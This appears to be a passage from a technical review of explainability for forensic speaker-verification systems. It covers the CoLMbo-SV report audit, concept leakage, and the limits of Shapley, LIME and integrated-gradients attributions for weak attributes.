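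One of the "phonemes" in ExPO is a catch-all for sounds that the recogniser cannot classify. This non-verbal category was among the better ones at separating speakers, which surprised the team. They suggest that laughter, breathing, coughing and speech rhythm carry information about identity. Background noise could also fall into this category, so a reader who sees a high similarity under the label "non-verbal" cannot tell whether the recordings share a person's laugh or the noise of a room.

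### Reports that describe the recordings but not the decision

*CoLMbo-SV* (Baali, Bisht and colleagues, 2026) tested the connection between a named property and a decision more directly. Its system compares two recordings and writes a report in the style of a forensic expert, ending with a verdict. A speaker-recognition network turns each recording into an *embedding*, a list of 192 numbers. Separate software measures 18 acoustic properties, such as pitch and signal-to-noise ratio. A language model writes the report from the embeddings and the measurements.

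The system can reach a decision through a written verdict, which had an equal error rate of 0.99% on a standard test, or through a numerical score from a small network attached to the embeddings. The team deliberately let both use information that does not appear in any report, because a decision based only on nameable properties would be less accurate.

The reports describe the recordings fairly well. On 600 pairs of recordings, 82% of the numbers in the reports matched the measurements within a small tolerance, and at least half matched in every report. Only 0.2% of reports, about one in the sample, had every number right, because a typical report contains about a hundred numbers. Baali and colleagues call this accuracy *numerical grounding*. They stress that a report can be well grounded without explaining the verdict, so they ran a three-stage audit.

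In the audit, the team first tested which properties the embeddings encode. For each of the 18 measurements and two further descriptions of voice quality, they trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that tries to recover a property from a network's internal values. Each probe had to tell whether the first recording in a pair had a much higher or lower value than the second. The team trained the probes on pairs from 700 speakers and tested them on 600 pairs from other speakers. A property counted as encoded if its probe reached at least 70% accuracy on the test pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Fourteen of the 20 properties met this threshold.

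Baali and colleagues then measured how sensitive each decision was to these properties. The probe for a property defines a direction in embedding space. They calculated how quickly the decision would change if the embeddings moved slightly in that direction, and compared this with the results for 200 random directions. The table gives some of the results.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Sensitivity of written verdict | Affects written verdict | Affects numerical score |
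|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pitch | 0.905 | 0.098 | yes | no |
| Roughness | 0.875 | 0.142 | yes | no |
| Pitch range | 0.764 | 0.076 | yes | yes |
| Third formant | 0.703 | 0.079 | yes | no |
| Second formant | 0.698 | 0.065 | not encoded | not encoded |
| Speaking rate | 0.602 | 0.075 | not encoded | not encoded |
| Voice-onset time, voiced sounds | 0.571 | 0.053 | not encoded | not encoded |

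All fourteen encoded properties affected the written verdict, but only pitch range and pitch variability affected the numerical score. Mean pitch was the easiest property to recover from the embeddings, yet it had no detectable effect on the numerical score. This is direct evidence that a system can encode a property without using it in a given decision. An explanation of how the system produces the verdict would also not explain how it produces the score, or vice versa, even though it uses the same embeddings to answer the same question in both cases.

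The fourteen properties include the signal-to-noise ratio and the background noise level, so the verdict may depend partly on recording conditions. Fourteen is not a firm count, because the third formant passed the 70% threshold with 70.3% and the second missed it with 69.8%.

The final stage compared the verdict with the report. On average, a report discussed 6.8 properties, and 83.5% of them affected the verdict. This is only slightly higher than the 81.2% expected from choosing properties at random, because 13 of the 16 properties a report could mention affected the verdict.

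A stricter test used the three properties to which the verdict on each pair was most sensitive. There were 118 different sets of three among the 600 pairs. The reports mentioned 52.3% of the top three properties for their own pair, and 49.6% of the top three for another pair chosen at random. Knowing which evidence mattered for a pair therefore barely helped to predict which properties its report would mention.

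Telling the language model which properties mattered did not make its reports more likely to mention them. The reports mentioned the named properties 48.6% of the time when they were the pair's own and 47.3% when they belonged to another pair, compared with 48.8% when the prompt named none. In 79% of cases, the report covered exactly the same properties as the one written without the instruction.

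This happens because another language model used the measurements and the correct answer to write the example reports for training, without any information about what had driven the verifier's decision. From these examples, CoLMbo-SV learned to describe two recordings in a fixed format, but it had no examples of how to select the evidence for a verdict. The reports also discuss speaking rate and voice-onset time (the delay before the vocal folds start to vibrate after a consonant), which the embeddings don't reliably encode.

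An earlier version of the system also left available information unused. The team compressed the measurements into eight learned vectors and gave the language model those instead of text. A separate decoder could recover the values from the vectors, but the language model hardly used this information. For two recordings with mean pitches of 146.4 and 356.1 hertz, it reported 111.2 and 206.2. When it received the measurements as text, it copied them correctly.

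Baali and colleagues list several limits to the audit. It calculates sensitivity but does not change a property and observe the effect on the verdict. The probes do not treat men and women separately, so the directions for pitch and formants may partly represent sex. A report counts as discussing a property if it contains the right words, whatever it claims. The tests cover only read speech and interviews, not telephone calls or forensic recordings.

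Sensitivity measures how fast the decision would change as a property changes, which is different from how much the property contributed to the decision. The audit also ignores direction, so it does not show whether roughness counted for or against a shared speaker. It does show that the reports barely adapt to each case.

### Values that carry more than their names

The soft gender comparison in Wu and colleagues' system may be an example of *leakage*, where the estimate for a named property carries information that the property itself does not. Researchers have studied leakage mostly in images. It occurs in *concept bottleneck models*, which first estimate named properties, or concepts, and then predict the class from those estimates alone. For example, a bird classifier might estimate whether the bird has a curved beak and a red wing, then name the species.

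*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes leakage about the class from leakage about other concepts. It illustrates both with a class that is positive if either of two concepts is present. When training put little emphasis on getting the concepts right, the model's values for the first concept resembled the class more than the concept itself.

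For example, suppose a model gives the first concept a value of 0.05 in an image where neither concept is present, and 0.30 in an image where only the second is present. Both values correctly mean that the first concept is probably absent, but the part of the model that predicts the class can learn to treat 0.30 as a sign of the positive class. An explanation would then credit the decision to the first concept, although the information came from the second.

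Parisini and colleagues describe a more serious case, in which a model recommends cancer treatment from features of a biopsy. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the named features record. The model may learn to encode signs of spread in its value for tumour grade. A doctor who corrected the grade would then unknowingly erase the information about spread.

Weak concepts are particularly prone to leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines leakage about the class as occurring when a concept's estimated value has more information about the class than its true value. If the true value has almost none, nearly all the class information in the estimate must be leakage, so it is a warning sign when a weak concept is surprisingly useful for predicting the class.

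*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) builds a test on this idea. The test adds concepts one at a time, starting with those whose true values correlate least with the class, and checks whether the model's estimates predict the class better than the true values do. In the paper's example of leakage, a model meant to recognise men stores the name of a basketball team in its value for "young".

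Rounding each concept to present or absent removes the intermediate values that could carry hidden information. Parisini and colleagues hold that leakage is impossible if the model also learns the concepts separately from the class. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes rounding as an ad-hoc measure.

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that rounding is not always enough. Most work on these models uses CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Researchers usually train on concept labels that are the same for every photograph of a species, even if the bird's legs or tail are out of sight. These labels agree with what people marked in the individual photographs only 82% of the time. A model can therefore match every label by recognising the species and outputting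 the concepts listed for it, and the rounded concepts will still identify the species. The two positions are compatible because the extra information here enters through the labels.

Saralajew and colleagues estimated how much accuracy the concepts alone can support by training classifiers on the concepts that people had marked in each photograph. The best classifier identified the right species 37.5% of the time, whereas published concept models exceed 70%. A model could exceed 37.5% using only these concepts, because a single person marked each photograph, sometimes wrongly, and a model may detect gradations that yes-or-no labels don't record.

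To find the source of the extra accuracy, the researchers restricted a model so that it computed each concept from a small patch of the image. The accuracy of a separate classifier using the concept values fell from 72% to 43%, so most of the extra information had come from outside the patch. But even the restricted model often used the bird's head to judge concepts about its body, wings and tail. In another type of model, covering the relevant part of the bird barely changed the concept's value.

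BA-LR's attributes are binary, so they can't encode extra information in intermediate values such as 0.30. But the network's training doesn't restrict each attribute to one property of the voice, so an attribute that analysts call "breathiness" may depend partly on pitch, much as the wing concepts depended on the head.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* argues that some leakage is acceptable when the list of concepts is incomplete, and Saralajew and colleagues agree that not every gain in accuracy is a defect. This is reasonable for a system whose main purpose is accuracy. But someone who must explain a decision needs to list the extra information separately, because otherwise the explanation credits weak attributes with the effect of unnamed evidence.

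Leakage is also hard to measure. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, found that the stability of their measure depended on which classifier they used to estimate it, and they tested it mainly on synthetic data. Even a low value doesn't show that a model uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) calculated leakage for four types of concept model, with one training run each. One type scored almost zero only because it predicted the class directly from the image instead of from its concepts.

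### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

An attribute's name is also doubtful if the system probably can't recognise that attribute at all. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues compared how easily simple classifiers learn concepts with how easily models learn the classes those concepts are supposed to explain. They measured precision, adjusted for how common each concept or class is. For scenes such as kitchens and bedrooms, the median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. For the birds in CUB, it was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species.

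In one of their examples, the explanation of why a model recognises a bathroom lists a toilet, a shower, a countertop, a bathtub and a screen door. The bathroom scored 43.3%, the toilet 39.9%, and the other four between 9.6% and 18.8%. A model that recognises bathrooms much better than bathtubs is unlikely to identify a bathroom by first finding the bathtub. The bathtub probably has weight in the explanation because bathtubs occur in bathrooms.

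Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that explanations should use only concepts that are easy to learn, though they note that this alone doesn't make an explanation correct. Their classifiers were linear, so a more complex model might detect some of these concepts better. Still, their results suggest checking whether a voice attribute is easy to learn before using it in an explanation. Voice-onset time would fail this check, because the probes in the CoLMbo-SV audit could hardly recover it. The common BA-LR attributes that the 88 acoustic descriptors predicted worst might fail too.

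The names also depend on the data used to find them. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same scene classifier twice, using two collections of labelled images. With one collection, the main reasons for recognising a hockey arena were a grandstand, a goal, an ice rink and a scoreboard, while with the other they were a plaything and a road. The second collection had labels for different objects and showed them in different surroundings. The two French studies of BA-LR also used different sets of recordings, which may be one reason they linked different attributes to phonation.

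## Contributions when the classifier is not a sum

A correctly named attribute still has no contribution of its own if the classifier does more than add. In neural networks and decision trees, the effect of one attribute usually depends on the others, which statisticians call an *interaction*. Suppose a score rises by 2 if two recordings share a rare attribute, by 0.1 if they share a common one, and by a further 1 if they share both:

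$$S(x_1,x_2)=2x_1+0.1x_2+x_1x_2$$

Suppose a classifier scores a pair of recordings as $0.1x_1 + 2x_2 + x_1x_2$, where $x_1$ is 1 if they share a common attribute, $x_2$ is 1 if they share a rare one, and each is 0 otherwise. Recordings that share both attributes score 3.1. One point of that score comes from the product term, and the model doesn't determine how to divide it between the attributes. The common attribute contributes 0.1 if it is added first and 1.1 if it is added last, while the rare one contributes 2 or 3. Adding an attribute last instead of first therefore raises the rare attribute's contribution by half, but multiplies that of the common attribute, which is weak evidence, by eleven.

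Removing the attributes one at a time from the full input lowers the score by 3 and 1.1. These drops add up to more than the score, so they can't be used directly as contributions. Every explanation method therefore needs a rule for dividing interactions between attributes, and a weak attribute's contribution can depend more on that rule than on the attribute's own effect.

### Fitting a linear model around the input

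LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) approximates the classifier by a sum near the input being explained. It creates variants of the input with some attributes switched off, runs the classifier on each, and gives more weight to variants closer to the original. It then fits a linear model to the weighted results and reports the coefficients as the attributes' contributions.

The example has four variants, including the original. If each attribute switched off multiplies a variant's weight by *w*, the best-fitting coefficients are

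$$2+\frac{1}{1+w}\quad\text{and}\quad 0.1+\frac{1}{1+w}$$

With *w* = 1, all variants count equally and the contributions are 2.5 and 0.6. With *w* = 0.1, they are 2.91 and 1.01. As *w* approaches zero, they approach the effects of removing each attribute alone, 3 and 1.1. Narrowing the neighbourhood, whose width is a setting of the method, can therefore nearly double the weak attribute's contribution while raising the strong attribute's by a fifth.

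LIME usually also limits how many attributes the linear model may use. A weak attribute excluded by this limit gets no coefficient, and its effect becomes part of the model's constant term and fitting error.

### Averaging over all orders

The Shapley value averages the two orders in the example and gives 2.5 to the rare attribute and 0.6 to the common one. For *n* features, let *v*(*S*) be the output attributed to knowing only the features in the set *S*. The value of feature *i* is

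$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where *N* is the set of all features. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*, and the bracket is the change when *i* joins them.

Lloyd Shapley proposed the formula in the 1950s to divide a team's winnings among its members, and it is the only rule that satisfies the following four axioms. The values add up to the difference between *v* when all features are known and *v* when none are. Two features with identical effects on *v* get equal values. If *v* is the sum of two functions, each feature's value for *v* is the sum of its values for those functions. A feature that never changes *v* gets zero.

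An attribute can have a small Shapley value but a large effect on the score. For example, one model might add 0.1 for each of ten attributes, while another adds 1 only if all ten are present. When an input with all ten is compared with a baseline that has none, every attribute has a Shapley value of 0.1 in both models, so the two explanations are identical. But removing one attribute from that input lowers the score by 0.1 in the first model and by 1 in the second.

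### Following a path from a reference

*Integrated gradients* is a method for models with smoothly changing outputs, such as neural networks. It moves all the features together in a straight line from a reference input $x'$ to the actual input $x$. At each step it measures the slope, meaning how fast the output changes with feature *i*, and it multiplies the average slope by the feature's total change. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give the formula as

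$$\text{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

For the score above, with a reference of zeros, the result is again 2.5 and 0.6. The two methods can disagree on other interactions. If the model is $x_1x_2^2$ and both features go from 0 to 1, integrated gradients gives them contributions of 1/3 and 2/3, while the Shapley value gives each 1/2.

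Integrated gradients also has a uniqueness theorem. Among methods that follow a path from the reference to the input, it is the only one that always treats interchangeable features alike. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) proves uniqueness results for both integrated gradients and a Shapley value with a single reference input. Each method is singled out by its own axioms, so a uniqueness result doesn't show which division of an interaction is right.

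Integrated gradients always assigns zero to a feature whose value equals its reference value, because the feature doesn't change between the reference and the input. With a reference of all zeros, every absent attribute therefore gets a contribution of zero, even if its absence affects the model's score.

A weak feature's contribution can also come from a part of the path far from the actual input. Suppose the output is $x_1+0.1x_2$, capped at 1, and the features go from (0, 0) to (2, 1). The output reaches the cap 48% of the way along the path. The contributions are 0.952 and 0.048, although a small change in either feature at the actual input has no effect.

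### Features that the model never reads

The Shapley formula needs the classifier's output when some features are missing, but most classifiers can't run without a complete input. Interventional Shapley values average the output over values of the missing features drawn independently of the known ones. Observational Shapley values instead draw the missing features from their distribution given the known ones, which is how body mass index got credit from a model that didn't use it.

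Suppose the model is $f=x_1$ and does not use a second feature, $x_2$. Both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.8, and both equal 1 in this case. With independent averaging, learning $x_2$ never changes the expected output, so $x_1$ contributes 1 and $x_2$ contributes 0.

If the method conditions on known features, learning $x_2$ first raises the expected output from 0 to 0.8, because $x_2$ predicts $x_1$. Learning $x_2$ after $x_1$ adds nothing, so its average effect is 0.4. The effect of $x_1$ is 1 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, which averages 0.6. If $x_2$ were −1 instead, the contributions would be 1.4 for $x_1$ and −0.4 for $x_2$, and $x_2$ would look like evidence against the result even though the classifier doesn't use it.

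Even a slight correlation can produce a contribution as large as that of a typical weak attribute. If $x_1$ were worth 2.30 and its correlation with $x_2$ were 0.04, $x_2$ would get 0.046 even though the model doesn't read it. We therefore can't conclude from a small conditional value that the model used the attribute.

This seems to break the axiom that gives zero to a feature without effect. Janzing and colleagues explain that the axiom concerns *v*, which does depend on $x_2$ when the method conditions on known features. They argue for independent averaging by distinguishing a property of the world from the number entered into the algorithm. Only the numbers cause the output, and changing one doesn't change the others. The popular software package SHAP originally defined its values by conditioning but used independent averaging as an easier approximation. Janzing and colleagues think SHAP's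 original definition was wrong and that independent averaging is correct.

The objection to independent averaging is that it can combine values that never occur together. Sarpong and Commey report that Aas, Jullum and Løland preferred conditioning for risk management because a model's output for impossible inputs can produce implausibly large contributions.

Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal in real data. The linear models $f=x_1$ and $g=3x_1-2x_2$ then give the same output for every real input. When both features equal 1 and have a mean of 0, independent averaging gives contributions of 1 and 0 for *f* but 3 and −2 for *g*, while conditioning gives 0.5 and 0.5 for both models. The models compute their outputs differently, so an account of the computation should distinguish them, but someone who cares only about behaviour on real inputs has no reason to.

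Chen and colleagues tested both approaches on applications with different purposes. They trained a linear model on data from the lending site LendingClub to predict the log-odds of default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value, then replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This is nearly guaranteed for a linear model, because a feature's interventional value is exactly how much the predicted log-odds fall when that feature is set to its average. The test confirms that interventional values predict the effect of editing the model's input, but a real applicant may be unable to change one feature without changing others.

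In the leukaemia data, ranking by observational values recovered more of the genes that determined the simulated drug response. Spreading credit across correlated genes is useful there because researchers want candidates for further tests. Chen and colleagues had similar success using independent averaging on a model that itself spread weight across correlated genes. That model took seconds to fit, while the observational calculation took six hours to prepare.

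Conditional values also depend on estimating how the features relate to each other. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes this estimation as non-trivial. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* describes conditional values as highly sensitive to sparse data. In the extreme case where every person in a dataset has a unique value for every feature, knowing any one feature identifies the person and therefore the output, so all features get equal credit, including those the model does not use.

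### Features that could not have changed the decision

Independent averaging gives zero to a feature the model never uses, but it can give a nonzero value to one the model uses only for other inputs. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) consider this a fundamental flaw. They call a feature *relevant* to a decision if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values guarantee the decision, whatever values the other features take, and *irrelevant* otherwise. A set is minimal if no feature can be removed without losing the guarantee.

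In one of their examples, the output is $x_2$ if $x_1=1$, and $x_3$ if $x_1=0$. For the input (1, 0, 1), $x_3$ is irrelevant because $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$ make the output 0 whatever the value of $x_3$. But if all eight possible inputs are equally likely, $x_3$ has a Shapley value of 1/8. This is because $x_3$ might determine the output when $x_1$ is unknown, so learning that $x_3=1$ makes an output of 1 more likely.

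The opposite happens for the input (1, 1, 1). The feature $x_1$ is relevant, because $x_1=1$ and $x_2=1$ guarantee the output of 1, but its Shapley value is zero. Learning $x_1$ raises the expected output by 1/4 if only $x_2$ is known and lowers it by 1/4 if only $x_3$ is known, and these effects cancel. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) generalises the example by using one feature to select between two copies of the same function, each with its own inputs.

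Huang and Marques-Silva also searched through Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1, and found cases where irrelevant features outrank relevant ones. An illustrative example shows how this can happen. Suppose a classifier accepts, meaning it outputs 1, whenever $x_4=0$. If $x_4=1$, it outputs $x_2$ when $x_3=1$ and $x_1$ when $x_3=0$. It therefore accepts an input of four ones. Fixing $x_1$ and $x_2$ at 1 guarantees acceptance, as does fixing $x_2$ and $x_3$ at 1, but fixing $x_4$ at 1 never helps to guarantee it.

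| Feature | Relevant | Usual Shapley value | Shapley value for guaranteeing the decision | Banzhaf index for guaranteeing the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | yes | 0.083 | 0.167 | 0.25 |
| $x_2$ | yes | 0.292 | 0.667 | 0.75 |
| $x_3$ | yes | 0 | 0.167 | 0.25 |
| $x_4$ | no | −0.125 | 0 | 0 |

The usual value of $x_4$ is larger in absolute size than those of two relevant features. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) concludes from such cases that Shapley values are misleading measures of importance. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) extends the result to classifiers with more than two classes and features with more than two values. It adds that an adversarial example that changes as few features as possible never changes an irrelevant one.

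The effect can be starker when the output is a number. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) presents models in which the only relevant feature gets a value of zero while the irrelevant ones get nonzero values. For example, suppose the output is 1 whenever $x_1=1$. When $x_1=0$, the output is 2 if $x_2=1$ and −2 if $x_2=0$. For the input (1, 1), $x_1$ alone guarantees the output, yet the Shapley values are 0 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_2$. *The Explanation Game* (2025) traces such results to averaging. Outputs in regions that have nothing to do with the prediction can change the average enough to give the features almost any Shapley values.

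The size of an irrelevant feature's contribution isn't always a mistake, though. The four-feature classifier automatically accepts the half of all inputs with $x_4=0$. Learning that $x_4=1$ rules out automatic acceptance and so makes acceptance less likely, and the contribution of −0.125 measures this effect. Relevance instead depends on which feature values were enough to secure the decision.

The same conflict arises in an additive voice score, where nobody disputes the contributions. Suppose the system accepts a trial despite a mismatch on the rare attribute A, which contributes −0.76. A mismatch is the result on A least favourable to acceptance, so holding it fixed can't help guarantee acceptance, and it is irrelevant by this definition. A match on attribute B, which contributes +0.39, may be relevant. Yet the mismatch has the larger contribution in absolute value, and a defence lawyer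 would want to see it.

### Repaired scores

In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) now locate the fault in *v*, the expected output, rather than in the Shapley value itself. They propose replacements for *v* that avoid the known failures. One natural replacement gives a set of features the value 1 if it guarantees the decision and 0 otherwise. In the table, this reduces the credit for $x_4$ to zero and gives $x_3$ some credit.

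*From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (2024) connects such scores with indices of voting power, which measure how often a voter is decisive. A feature's Banzhaf index in the table is the share of combinations of the other features that become sufficient when that feature is added. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) develops both Shapley and Banzhaf scores. Both columns give zero to the irrelevant feature but divide the credit among the relevant ones differently, so one still has to choose a rule for sharing it.

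*Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) proves that two decision trees with the same predictions always receive the same corrected scores. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), a study in database theory, offers related measures as viable candidates for addressing the drawbacks. *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Marques-Silva, July 2026) presents a further successor, nuSHAP.

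Scores that respect relevance can take a lot of computation. Huang and Marques-Silva describe a class of logical circuits for which exact Shapley values are easy to calculate, but deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete, so no fast general method is known or expected. For decision trees, there are fast methods for finding the relevant features.

The repaired scores also lose information that matters for weak attributes. A score based on guaranteeing the decision has no negative entries, so the explanation omits evidence against the decision. For numerical outputs, Létoffé and colleagues treat two outputs as the same if they differ by no more than a chosen tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is 0.25, each weak attribute can lower the output by 0.1, and every other attribute can change it by more than 0.25 alone. If there are two weak attributes, both are irrelevant. Adding a third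 makes all three relevant because their combined effect can exceed the tolerance, even though their individual effects are unchanged.

### What cannot be inferred from a contribution

People often use contributions to predict what would happen if an attribute changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that no method that is both complete and *linear* can support this use in general. A method is complete, as before, if its contributions add up to the output minus the average output over a reference distribution. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of one term per feature, each feature gets the contribution it would get if its term were the whole model. The standard Shapley explanations and integrated gradients have both properties.

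The theorem also requires that the feature can vary within some range around its actual value, and that the reference includes values outside that range. In addition, the class of possible models must be flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple, piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough.

No procedure that uses only the contributions can guarantee better results than random guessing when predicting whether a slight increase in a feature would raise or lower the output. If a procedure's worst-case probability of recognising a model whose output would rise is *p*, its worst-case probability of recognising one whose output would fall is at most 1 − *p*. The same limit applies to deciding whether the output responds to the feature at all.

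The proof relies on the fact that a model can be changed far from the input without changing its behaviour nearby. When a model has only one feature, that feature's contribution is the model's output at the input minus its average output. If the model is flat at 0 near the input, but its outputs elsewhere are high enough to make the average 0.5, the contribution is −0.5, even though small changes to the feature have no effect. The contribution can also be zero when the model slopes steeply near the input, if its average output equals its output at the input. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any local behaviour and any contribution, some model has both.

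This matters most for small contributions, because readers tend to take them as evidence that a feature is unimportant. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers concluded from near-zero Shapley values that the corresponding eligibility criteria had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival. A value near zero doesn't justify that conclusion without further knowledge of the model.

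Trained models might behave better than the counterexamples in a worst-case theorem, so Bilodeau and colleagues also worked out an average case. For models of the form $ax^n-x$ with a randomly chosen *a*, and a suitable reference distribution, the sign of the contribution differs from the direction of change at least a quarter of the time.

They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. They tested whether explanation methods could predict if raising a feature would increase the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as random guessing. LIME and methods based on the slope at the input could do better on simple tabular data, but on images all methods were close to guessing.

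Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature in question and running the model again. This is practical for voice attributes because each has three possible observations in a trial, so trying both alternatives for 205 attributes, one at a time, takes 410 extra runs. These runs show how changing each attribute alone affects the score in that trial. They won't reveal every interaction, because there are far too many combinations to test.

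### What simple models escape

The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, whose contributions reveal the coefficients once the input and the reference averages are known. It also spares the slope itself as a guide to very small changes. More generally, interventional Shapley values have a simple form for additive scores. If the features in *S* are known, the expected score is

$$v(S)=b+\sum_{j\in S}f_j(x_j)+\sum_{j\notin S}\operatorname{E}[f_j(X_j)]$$

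where E is the average over the reference population. Adding feature *i* replaces its average term with its actual term and leaves everything else alone. The change is the same in every order, so

$$\phi_i=f_i(x_i)-\operatorname{E}[f_i(X_i)]$$

This holds even if the features are correlated, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Completeness and linearity lead to the same formula, since linearity lets us treat each term separately and completeness then fixes its contribution as the term minus its average.

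An additive score therefore has no interactions to divide among the attributes, but a single contribution still doesn't describe an attribute's whole term. The one-feature models in the proof were also additive, and their contributions were not a reliable guide to the effect of small changes. A voice score avoids this problem because its developer can publish a table of all three values of each attribute's term, which anyone can use to look up the effect of a different observation. There is no such table for an attribute whose effect depends on 204 others.

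### Ranking attributes that overlap

Another impossibility theorem concerns rankings instead of forecasts. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint by three independent researchers, consider models retrained with different random settings. They ask for a ranking of features that is *faithful*, placing one feature above another whenever the model gives the first more importance; *stable*, staying the same after retraining; and *complete*, which here means ordering every pair without ties.

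No ranking can have all three properties if two features overlap so much that some trained models rely more on one and others more on the other. A complete ranking must rank one of the two above the other, and a stable ranking must keep that order for every model. A ranking that does both is wrong about the models that rely more on the lower-ranked feature.

The proof takes four lines, and Caraker and colleagues also checked it by computer. Their estimates of the problem's severity depend on stronger assumptions. For boosted decision trees, which add many small trees in sequence, their basic formula predicts that when two features have a correlation of 0.9, the dominant one gets 5.26 times the importance of the other. But the ratios they measured were between 1.30 and 2.49, depending on tree depth.

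One study reports unstable importance rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Its remedy is to train at least 25 models and average the importance values, accepting ties between interchangeable features. The averages describe what models of that kind tend to rely on, but they don't explain the particular model that made a decision.

The theorem does not rule out a faithful explanation for a single fixed model, and it concerns average importance over a dataset, not contributions to one score. But the argument applies whenever retraining changes the order of two features. This could easily happen with weak attributes of nearly equal importance, even if they are uncorrelated. Caraker and colleagues describe a credit model in which income and the ratio of debt to income are strongly correlated. Retraining on the same data can change which of the two ranks first, and therefore the main reason given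 to a rejected applicant.

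## Telling a small contribution from none

A contribution of +0.04 may only be an error around zero. This can happen because developers estimate an attribute's parameters from a limited number of recordings, because many explanation algorithms rely on random samples, or because the voices or microphones in a case differ from those in the developers' data. An additive score needs no sampling, so its terms are the same every time they are computed. Those terms remain faithful to the model when its parameters are wrong or conditions change, but they can then misrepresent the evidence.

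### Errors in the estimated parameters

Attribute C, which is poorly detected and which half of all speakers have, adds 0.048 when both recordings show it. This contribution depends on the square of the gap between the attribute's two detection rates, *p*₁ − *p*₀ = 0.20. If the estimated gap has a standard error (the typical size of an estimation error) of 0.05, a 95% range for the gap runs from about 0.10 to 0.30. With the overall detection rate held fixed, the contribution then ranges from 0.012 to 0.105, a nearly ninefold spread. For attribute A, which is rare and has a gap of 0.69, the same standard error gives a contribution range of only 2.24 to 2.77.

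A's range is wider in absolute terms, so errors in strong attributes can still distort the total more. Holding the overall detection rate fixed also makes A look better than it is, because it hides most of A's sensitivity to false detections.

The sign of C's entry is not evidence that the attribute works, because squaring the gap makes a match count in favour of the same speaker whatever the estimate is. If the system detected C at random, the estimated gap would still be 0.10 or more about one time in twenty, and a match would then add at least 0.012.

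A standard error of 0.05 requires about 190 recordings of people who have C and 190 of people who lack it, all from different speakers. Estimating the contribution to within 10% would take about 19,000 of each.

Tree-based models have the same problem. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) calculates a range for each Shapley value when the numbers stored in a decision tree are uncertain. In its experiments, one feature ranks above another only if their ranges do not overlap. This rule is cautious because a single error can shift both values together without changing their order. The paper describes comparing the two features under the same stored numbers as more appropriate, but leaves a detailed study for later.

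None of these ranges accounts for a change in recording conditions. Suppose a telephone line raises C's drop-in probability from 0.35 to 0.45 and leaves *p*₁ unchanged. A match is then worth 0.010, but an explanation based on the original recordings still gives 0.048. Collecting more recordings under the original conditions would only narrow the range around the wrong value. *RoSHAP* (2026) cites earlier work in which contributions were especially unstable for inputs unlike the training data. The developer has to re-estimate the detection rates on recordings that resemble those in the case.

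### Errors from sampling

The exact Shapley value of one attribute among 205 is an average over about 10⁶¹ combinations of the others, so programs use a random sample. In the basic method described in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024), the program draws random sets of the other attributes, records how much adding the attribute to each set changes the output, and averages the changes. If those changes have a standard deviation of 0.4, a hundred draws give a standard error of 0.04, which is as large as many weak contributions.

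KernelSHAP estimates all the values together by regression. It fills in absent features from a background sample, so its results also depend on the background the user chooses. LIME varies between runs because it generates random variants of the input. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measures this variation first to tell real changes in an explanation from noise. Its KernelSHAP settings include an L1 penalty, which can set small values to exactly zero, so a zero in such an explanation may come from the algorithm rather than the model.

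Sampling is often a minor cause of disagreement. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports a variance of 0.007 between KernelSHAP runs on one model, compared with 0.145 between models. TreeSHAP, an exact method for decision trees, gave identical values in ten runs. But a low average variance can hide large relative errors in small values. *Exact power indices for plurality-voting ensembles* (2026) compared sampled and exact values for each classifier's influence in a voting group. Sampling mostly recovered the rankings well, but in a few cases its agreement with the exact ranking was below 0.3. Some relative errors were also large, probably because the true values were so small.

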